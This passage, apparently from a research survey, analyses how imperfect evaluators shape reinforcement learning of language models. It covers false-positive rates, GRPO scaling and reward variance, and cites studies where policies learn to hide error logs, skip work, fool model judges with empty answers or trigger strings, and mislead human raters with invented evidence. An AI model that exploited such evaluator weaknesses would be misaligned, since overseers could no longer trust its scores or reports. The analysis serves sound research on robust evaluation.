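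This happens because training reinforces a method each time the policy samples it, and the policy samples the more common method more often. Losing the careful method does no harm on that prompt, because both methods succeed. It could matter on a harder prompt where only the careful method works, if the policy still favors the other method there.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The equation for p assumes that the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an output is good. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. It calls errors systematic when they depend on the prompt and on features of the output, such as a keyword or a near-miss answer. Only the rates of systematic errors can change during training, as the policy learns to avoid or trigger them.

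An example with three kinds of output shows why this matters:

| Kind of output | Share at the start | Share that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 50% | 90% |
| Plainly bad | 45% | 10% |
| Bad but polished | 5% | 100% |

The evaluator passes 19% of bad outputs, so J is 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71, and a developer who measured it before training would see little reason to worry. Early in training, the policy improves as the plainly bad outputs disappear. Once they are gone, the policy can raise its average score further only by replacing good outputs with polished bad ones. As this happens, the false positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.1.

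Wrongly rejecting good answers is less dangerous than wrongly accepting bad ones. If an evaluator rejects good answers in a certain layout, the policy can switch to another layout and keep improving. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic wrongful rejections delayed training, but the policy still reached roughly the normal result. Systematic wrongful acceptances could make it plateau at a worse level or collapse.

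### When care has a cost

In Rad and colleagues' model, an output's score depends only on whether it is good. The earlier arithmetic also included a penalty for care. Generalising that arithmetic produces a threshold for J, though this extension is an illustration and not a published result.

If care raises the chance of a good output by d but carries a score penalty of c, and the evaluator's errors are random, careful work scores higher only if J is greater than c/d.

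Suppose careful work succeeds 80% of the time, hasty work succeeds 30% of the time, and careful work carries a penalty of 0.1. Then d is 0.5 and the threshold for J is 0.2. The table gives the scores for three evaluators. Each score is the chance of a pass, minus the penalty if the work is careful.

| Evaluator | TPR | FPR | J | Careful score | Hasty score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
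| Strong | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.41 | Care leads by 0.25 |
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.695 | Haste leads by 0.025 |
| Weak, with display added | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.765 | Haste leads by 0.075 |

The weak evaluator in the second row still passes good outputs more often than bad ones. Without the cost, Rad and colleagues' result would apply and training would slowly improve the policy, but with it the policy drifts towards hasty work and a success rate of 30%. An evaluator with a J of 0.25 would lead it to careful work and a success rate of 80%. So a small difference in J around the threshold changes where training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there.

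In the third row, the policy has learned a display that takes no effort, such as a confident closing summary, and uses it in careful and hasty outputs alike. Good outputs pass at the same rate as before, but the display gets more bad ones past the evaluator. Both scores rise, but the hasty score rises more because hasty work produces more bad outputs, and its lead over the careful score triples.

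Display can also make training favor hasty work when the evaluator is strong. If both kinds of work use display, this happens once the false positive rate exceeds 0.7. If only hasty work uses it, a rate of about 0.56 is enough.

Economists have found similar thresholds in other settings. Malenfant restates Holmstrom's 1982 model of teamwork, in which each worker bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only a share of what the team produces. Workers therefore put in less effort than would be best for the team as a whole. J corresponds to that share, because the policy receives only J times the improvement that care brings.

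*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) is more closely related. It models people who face an imperfect test and choose high effort only if the cost of that effort is no greater than a gain that depends on the test. A more precise test can backfire in this model because the extra effort may come from unqualified people trying to pass.

### Standardising the scores can favour haste

The condition J > c/d compares average scores, but GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation. When the evaluator is lenient, that division can reverse the outcome.

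With the same success rates and cost, an evaluator that passes every good output and 75% of bad ones has a J of 0.25, just above the threshold. Careful outputs then have a higher average score than hasty ones, 0.85 against 0.825. But if each group contains four careful and four hasty outputs, all eight pass in about 38% of groups, and their scores differ only by the 0.1 deducted from the careful ones. The standard deviation in such a group is 0.05, so the careful outputs get an advantage of −1 and the hasty ones +1. The small deduction therefore affects training as strongly as a correct verdict on right and wrong would.

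Averaged over all groups, hasty outputs come out ahead by about 0.58, so training would favour haste even though care earns more reward per output. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, and the simple threshold holds for that variant. Developers who use ordinary GRPO could avoid the problem by applying the length penalty after standardising the scores, or by making it matter only for outputs far beyond a reasonable length.

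### Accurate rankings with tiny margins

Reward models give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this size matters a great deal for training.

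Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

with the other properties of the policy and the training held fixed. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises by a factor of 10. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training, and accuracy does not appear in it. The proof rests on the fact that when likely outputs all score about the same, small changes to the policy barely change its expected score. The training program then has almost no slope to follow, and Razin and colleagues show that the slope cannot steepen quickly either.

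A second theorem concerns a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible output. For such a policy, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. There is also another reward model that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly but makes training fast, because it gives one very good output a much higher score than all the others. The speed of training then depends on how often the starting policy produces that output.

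Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a stronger reward model in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset, and built a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, along with the true reward.

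| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models even did better than the true reward. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. With only six reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, the exact correlations mean little, but the ordering fits the theory.

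High variance does not guarantee quality. In longer training runs, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their mistakes. In a second set of experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

The theorem is compatible with the formula J/σ, in which a smaller standard deviation makes the gap larger, because the theorem concerns training on unscaled scores, while GRPO rescales them within each group. Rescaling can enlarge small differences between scores, but it has no effect when all the scores in a group are the same. If a pass-or-fail evaluator passes 99% of outputs, about 92% of groups of eight contain only passes and provide no training signal.

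Rescaling also doesn't help when effort is penalized. Suppose a reward model scores careful answers 0.51 and hasty ones 0.50. It ranks every such pair correctly, but a length penalty of 0.1 on the careful answer lowers its reward to 0.41. Rescaling the group afterwards only widens the hasty answer's lead. A reward model can therefore rank answers with perfect accuracy and still train a policy to give hasty ones.

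### Evaluators who see only part of the work

So far, the evaluator's errors have been given as rates. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derive them from the evaluator seeing only a log or summary of what the agent did, which is common with coding agents.

In their model, the evaluator uses what is visible to form a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the output with the higher expected value under that belief. A reward model trained on those preferences learns how good the work looks. With unlimited data, training then produces the policy with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

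The two values differ by the evaluator's mistakes. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose that training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is in fact worse. For both to hold, E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for the trained policy. Either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. This is the core of Lang and colleagues' main theorem, which they prove for cases where the same events always produce the same visible record. They name the two possibilities:

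- Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the policy's work more than before, and the policy looks better as a result.
- Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates the work less than before, but the policy has given up true value to achieve this.

The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The meeting leaves the supervisor better informed but sets the project back.

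"Deceptive" describes the policy's effect on the evaluator and does not imply intent. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about the second installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who seldom suspects hiding will prefer a log without error messages, so the policy learns to hide errors.

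Their other example directly concerns low effort. An agent must install Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the NumPy installation writes to the log only if it fails. The agent can instead request a verbose log, which the evaluator finds tiresome when everything has gone well, or skip installing NumPy.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. In a simplified reward scheme, success is worth 1, or 0.9 with a verbose log, and failing or skipping is worth 0. Let t be the probability the evaluator assigns to success when the log is empty.

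| What the agent does | What the log contains | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installs with the default log | Nothing after success, an error after failure | 0.50 | 0.5 × t |
| Installs with a verbose log | A full record | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Skips the installation | Nothing | 0 | t |

The default installation is the best choice, but it never has the highest apparent value. The evaluator rewards the agent for doing nothing if it is trusting (t above 0.45) and for the verbose log if it is suspicious (t below 0.45). In the trusting case, the agent skips the work even though effort carries no penalty, because only an attempt can fail visibly.

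Lang and colleagues found the same switch when they computed the learned policies in small simulated versions of their examples. The predicted threshold matched every case of the error-hiding example and all but four cases of the NumPy example. These simulations used artificial evaluators and a handful of possible actions, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how often language models behave this way.

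They also tried a learning method that uses knowledge of what the evaluator can see and believes. In three of four test cases where ordinary training chose a worse policy, this method found the best one, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in an error-hiding case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's preferences therefore contain no information about how much worse suppression is, and more feedback of the same kind cannot supply it.

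The theorem also assumes that the evaluator does not know how the policy behaves. An evaluator who knew exactly how often this agent skipped installations, and reasoned perfectly, would discount its empty logs by the right amount, so apparent and true value would agree on average. Raters who discover omissions may become more sceptical over time, but in the NumPy example general scepticism only moves the agent from skipping the work to over-documenting it, because an empty log still looks the same whether the agent did the work or skipped it.

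## How well human and automated evaluators tell good outputs from bad

The theory so far has taken the evaluator's error rates as given. Researchers measure these rates without any training, by collecting a fixed set of outputs, establishing which are good, and counting how often the evaluator misjudges them. The results range from checkers that almost never pass a wrong answer to model judges that pass responses that contain no answer.

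### Human raters

People usually supply the "true" labels, so their own accuracy is hard to measure. One option is to ask many people about the same item and measure how much they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. In the main dataset, each item is a pair of short texts, and the annotator decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

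In a sample of 1,000 such items, at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179. Even if the annotators were unanimous on those 179 items and just under 80% of them agreed on each of the others, an average annotator would match the majority only about 84% of the time. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because many of the items are ambiguous. But a model trained on one person's verdicts would still get a different score from another person.

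When a task has an objective answer, audits can count mistakes. Gupta and Joshi collect several of these counts. About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Annotation errors affected 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. In HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

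These conditions are fairly favourable for human raters, because a pair of short texts or one step of a calculation takes little time to read. Judging whether a coding agent has properly repaired a large program takes much longer. The counts show that human labels that look careful contain many errors, but they don't isolate how easily length, confident wording or formatting sways raters. They also don't separate experts from other raters or compare different time limits.

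### Recounting the errors on MATH-500

The MATH-500 error rates in the earlier examples come originally from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They examined two evaluators' verdicts on 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly passed none. The model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly passed 168.

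Dividing these counts by 500 gives the percentages that Gupta and Joshi report as error rates, and from which the earlier table derived a J of 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. But J requires wrongful rejections as a share of the correct answers and wrongful passes as a share of the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues label their percentages "marginal rates", meaning shares of all 500 answers. If C of the answers were correct, the judge's true index is

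$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{C} - \frac{168}{500 - C}$$

No value of C makes this larger than about 0.04. The paper reports that the untrained model solves 52% of these problems, which would be 260 correct answers. The table uses that number.

| Evaluator | Correct answers passed, of 260 | Wrong answers passed, of 240 | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker | 208 | 0 | 0.80 − 0.00 = 0.80 |
| Model judge | 179 | 168 | 0.69 − 0.70 = −0.01 |

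The checker is somewhat worse than the earlier figure implied, and the judge is close to useless. (The earlier arithmetic still holds for any evaluator with a J of 0.5, but this judge isn't one.)

The paper's model verifier is a weak example of a model judge, though. The paper describes it as a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that sees the problem and the solution but no reference answer. In one published example, the verifier passed a response that misstated the sum it was supposed to compute and then printed a long series of empty answer boxes. The published example of a wrongful rejection comes from a rule-based checker, which rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction.

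### Rule-based checkers

Such formatting errors are typical. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers pass are correct, but the checkers pass only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they pass 35% to 58% of correct answers, so their J there cannot exceed 0.58 even if they never pass a wrong answer.

The accuracy of automated mathematics checkers depends heavily on settings that a developer might never look at. One audit tested four configurations of popular checkers on rewrites of the reference answer that were certain to be mathematically equal to it. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half. The audit also found that one checker always accepts answers that are off by one when the correct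 answer is 10,000 or more.

An audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. This frequently quoted figure is easy to misread in the same way as the MATH-500 percentages. It is a share of rejections, while the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, which also depends on how many responses it passed. If 38.5% of rejections and all passes were correct, a checker that rejected 600 of every 1,000 responses would miss 231 of 631 correct answers, or 37%. If it rejected only 200, it would miss 77 of 877, or 9%.

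### Test suites

Test suites mostly err the other way, by passing wrong programs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell, with the largest drop between 19% and 29% depending on how many attempts each model had. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. But researchers who inspected these programs found that only about half were wrong, and that the larger suite had been too strict about the rest. An audit can therefore misjudge an evaluator if the gold evaluator it relies on makes mistakes.

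The problem is more serious for whole software projects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of repair tasks from real projects, each with tests that decide whether a repair succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests. It found such a repair for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on its first attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep revising.

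In the same audit, language models wrote additional tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they rejected the correct repair. Adding tests therefore does not necessarily solve the problem. Whether an evaluator tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones depends on who wrote the tests as well as on the kind of evaluator.

Even formal proof checking can accept a bad output. Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. If someone has translated a hard problem into a trivially true statement, a trivial proof will pass.

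### Model judges

Model judges are the main option when no answer key or test exists, so they matter most for hard-to-check tasks. Studies report their discrimination in several different measures, but these convert to J. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects), so

J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. For an evaluator that only passes or fails outputs, AUC equals balanced accuracy, and the same conversion applies. The table converts figures that Gupta and Joshi report.

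| Evaluator | Material | Reported figure | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 18 model judges | Harder half of disputed rubric criteria | Balanced accuracy 84.8% | 0.70 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | Passes 2.0% of wrong answers, rejects 39.2% of correct ones | 0.59 |
| Model verifier | General questions | AUC 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Rule-based verifier | General questions | AUC 0.61 | 0.22 |
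| Worst of 18 model judges | Harder half of disputed rubric criteria | Balanced accuracy 55.7% | 0.11 |

The rows come from different studies with different outputs, so they cannot be used to rank these evaluators, but they do show how widely evaluators vary. By the earlier formula, care that raises the chance of a good output from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the expected score by 0.28 with the best of the 18 judges and by 0.04 with the worst.

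Ordinary error rates also don't measure how easily a judge can be fooled. Researchers gave judges responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that usually introduces reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B passed 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and the study found that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. When the concern is low effort, this is the worst kind of error, because the judge gives full marks to a response that took no work.

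Another group searched for short strings that make a judge output "yes" and raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound, and more realistic strings added to a wrong answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

### Why more judges help so little

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. The mathematical basis for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that if each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as voters are added.

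Kohli tested whether model judges err independently. He gave the 1,000 items described above to nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, and counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the majority of the 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 that both judges fail on exactly the same items.

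A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

However large k becomes, the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/φ, here about 2.6. The first five judges already provide 1.96.

The effect on accuracy is severe, as the table shows. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses. The other three rows are datasets about relationships between short texts. For the last column, Kohli simulated the accuracy that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would reach if they erred independently.

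| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The judges' majority vote did no better than the best single judge, and on three datasets it did worse. Finding the best judge requires knowing the right answers, so a developer could not always pick it in advance. Removing a judge often improved accuracy, as it did on MNLI for six of the nine possible removals.

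Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.389 for judges from different companies and about 0.436 for judges from the same company. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More complex ways of combining votes, including weighting each judge by its known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, except for methods that were too unstable to rely on.

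Models may interpret ambiguous sentences differently from people, so some of the judges' shared "errors" could be a shared reading. That could explain part of the result, but the nine judges still had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, which has definite right answers. All four datasets ask for a choice among two or three labels, so the correlation could be different for judges reviewing code or long reports.

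By the same formula, panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people for two reasons. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels from the pool of 100, which gave it one more vote than the panel of judges. The majority of that pool also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error.

The result is more worrying for training than it would seem from the accuracy figures alone, because voting removes judges' independent random errors but keeps the errors they share, which a policy may be able to exploit.

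The formula can also help plan an audit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although the prompt's difficulty may explain some of that correlation. At 0.53, eight answers to one prompt provide about as much information about the checker's overall error rate as 1.7 answers to different prompts. An audit should therefore cover many prompts instead of sampling many answers to a few.

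### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

An error rate measured on one model's outputs may not hold for a better model's outputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification* with 14 open models and GPT-4o. Each model wrote and judged answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, 4,444 in total. The researchers selected eight of each model's answers to each problem for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. The judge received the problem and one proposed solution, without the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

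As the models writing the answers became stronger, the judges' true negative rate (the share of wrong answers they caught) fell substantially, while their true positive rate rose only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17. J cannot exceed the true negative rate, so this judge's J on the strongest model's answers was at most 0.17.

Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the judges' ability to reject wrong answers to it. This suggests that strong models' wrong answers are harder to reject because they are more convincing, not simply because strong models fail only on hard problems. A judge may also make the same mistakes. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on some benchmarks, two models agreed 60% of the time on wrong answers.

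The decline is easy to miss. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of its correct answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones (a true negative rate of 0.68). Judging reduces the share of wrong answers from 60% to 35% among those that pass. Now suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of its correct answers but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. Judging then reduces the share of wrong answers only from 20% to 18%. A developer who tracked only the quality of approved answers would see an improvement, even though the judge now barely reduces the share of wrong answers.

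Judges were also worse at recognizing correct answers when the problems were harder. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that judges wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter, so even a careful, correct answer to one of the hardest problems had only about an even chance of passing. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the judges' written reasoning showed mistakes in their own attempts to solve the problems.

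A stronger judge helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where judging improved steadily with the judge's own ability to solve such problems. On easy problems the judge's ability made little difference, and on hard ones it mattered only above a threshold. When the model writing the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o filtered out bad answers little better than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and neither helped much.

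These results come from tasks with definite answers, and the models that wrote and judged the outputs are now well behind the strongest, so the specific rates are out of date. The relationship could still hold whenever a judge is no stronger than the model it judges, which is usually the case when a developer trains its best model.

### From a fixed set to a changing policy

Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, none of which had trained against the judge. A policy in training also shifts toward the kinds of mistakes that the evaluator rewards.

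Suppose a judge passes every response that consists only of a stock opening phrase, and one in 1,000 bad outputs is such a response. This weakness adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the measured false positive rate, and a sample of 500 bad outputs has about a 61% chance of containing none of these responses. Training could still make them common, as in the earlier example of polished bad outputs.

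Audits that search for weaknesses have the opposite limitation. The attacker on SWE-bench Verified searched for incorrect repairs that would pass, and a policy trying ordinary repairs might never find them. Gupta and Joshi found that 13 leading models exploited script-based graders on tool-use tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Those models were no longer learning from the graders, so it is unclear from these rates whether training would have made an exploit more common.

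Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a policy produces wrong answers that earn it a higher score when repeated, and point out that nobody has measured this directly during training. The rate depends on how often the policy happens to produce whatever triggers the higher score, how much the trigger raises the score, and how long training continues, and only training runs can measure these together.

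## Training experiments with human raters and reward models

Researchers study how a weak evaluator affects a policy by training the policy against it and measuring the results with a gold evaluator, a stronger or independent evaluator that they treat as the best available measure of true quality. The earliest careful measurements used a large reward model as the gold evaluator because human labels were too expensive. Later experiments tested people directly.

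### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and tracked the large one's scores.

They optimized in two ways. One was ordinary training. The other, best-of-n selection, involves no training: the policy writes n outputs and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. Either way, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

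$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly further optimization erodes it. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Ordinary training produced a similar rise and fall in quality over a much longer distance.

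They explain the shape by two kinds of error in the small reward model. If its score is true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, half of any gain in the score is noise. This wastes optimization but never lowers quality. They attribute the fall mostly to the second kind, errors on outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

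Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out errors in the labels themselves. They call this its main limitation, since real labellers may choose an output that only appears to be what they wanted. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so an output it wrongly scored highly would have counted as good.

### A test with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at spotting its errors. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks.

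In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy picked one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

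For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had raters judge the policy's outputs from before and after training. Raters did not know which version they were judging and earned more for correct judgments. Groups of three to five people provided the correct answers to the reading questions, without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed the full test suite, which had 34 tests on average.

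These raters' verdicts played no part in the training, which used three substitutes:

- A task-specific reward model learned from other people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind.
- A general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

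The programming reward was crude, but its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. The full test suite's correlation with those verdicts was only 0.49.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved more of them. The table shows the raters' errors before and after training. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both times.

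| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

When half of the outputs are correct, J equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. The question-answering policy was right about half the time, so this formula approximately applies. It shows the raters' J falling from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward model, and from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. A developer who then trained on the raters' verdicts from the task-specific case would have rewarded wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

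On programming, raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply getting careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, which shows that the result was not due to a few gullible people.

### How wrong outputs got past the raters

The question-answering policy invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. Before training, its argument for a wrong answer might quote something irrelevant or end up supporting the other option. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and raters cited invented statistics in some of them as their reason for agreeing.

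Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the earlier version's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full suite. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on tests.

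This is close to what the multitask model predicts when an evaluator measures only part of the work. Training rewarded the policy for handling simple inputs well but gave no extra reward for difficult ones. The policy got better at simple inputs, including some that were never scored in training.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The raters' false positive rate rose much less than under the substitute rewards. On the reading questions, the policy's arguments were often unconvincing even when its answers were right, because training had not rewarded it for arguing well.

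Wen and colleagues replaced the reward while keeping the task the same, which is nearly the experiment needed to isolate the effect of weak evaluation. But they measured whether outputs were correct and whether they misled people, not how much work went into them. Their results therefore can't distinguish a policy that cuts corners from one that tries just as hard as before and becomes more persuasive.

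### The missing passages

The question-answering result has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not reliably score whether an argument about it was right.

The policy also had little information, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough to answer the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. When the critics reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

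Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

When the researchers kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the restored text, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so that part of the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

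Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack full information too. This describes their raters fairly, since most people need far more than three minutes to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the policy, which could not have answered most questions without it. The paper doesn't mention that the policy lacked the passage either.

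The repair restored the text to both the evaluator and the policy, so the effects of weak evaluation and the policy's lack of ability cannot be separated. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the repaired policy's remaining wrong answers, still more than a quarter of the total, would have misled raters more than before.

The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not retrain the programming policy to check whether either flaw mattered. But most descriptions were complete, and a reward for passing two easy tests is a realistic weak evaluator, so the programming result is the better evidence that training can make human raters less accurate.

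### How much of a rising score is real

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a policy's gain in score reflects better work. In economics, rent-seeking means obtaining income without producing anything of matching value, as when a firm wins favours from a regulator. Here the policy is like the firm, and the reward model is like the regulator.

They put all scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. If z_p is an output's score from the reward model used in training and z_g its score from the gold evaluator, the output's rent is

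$$\rho = z_p - z_g$$

The capture index compares how much the two scores change during training:

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

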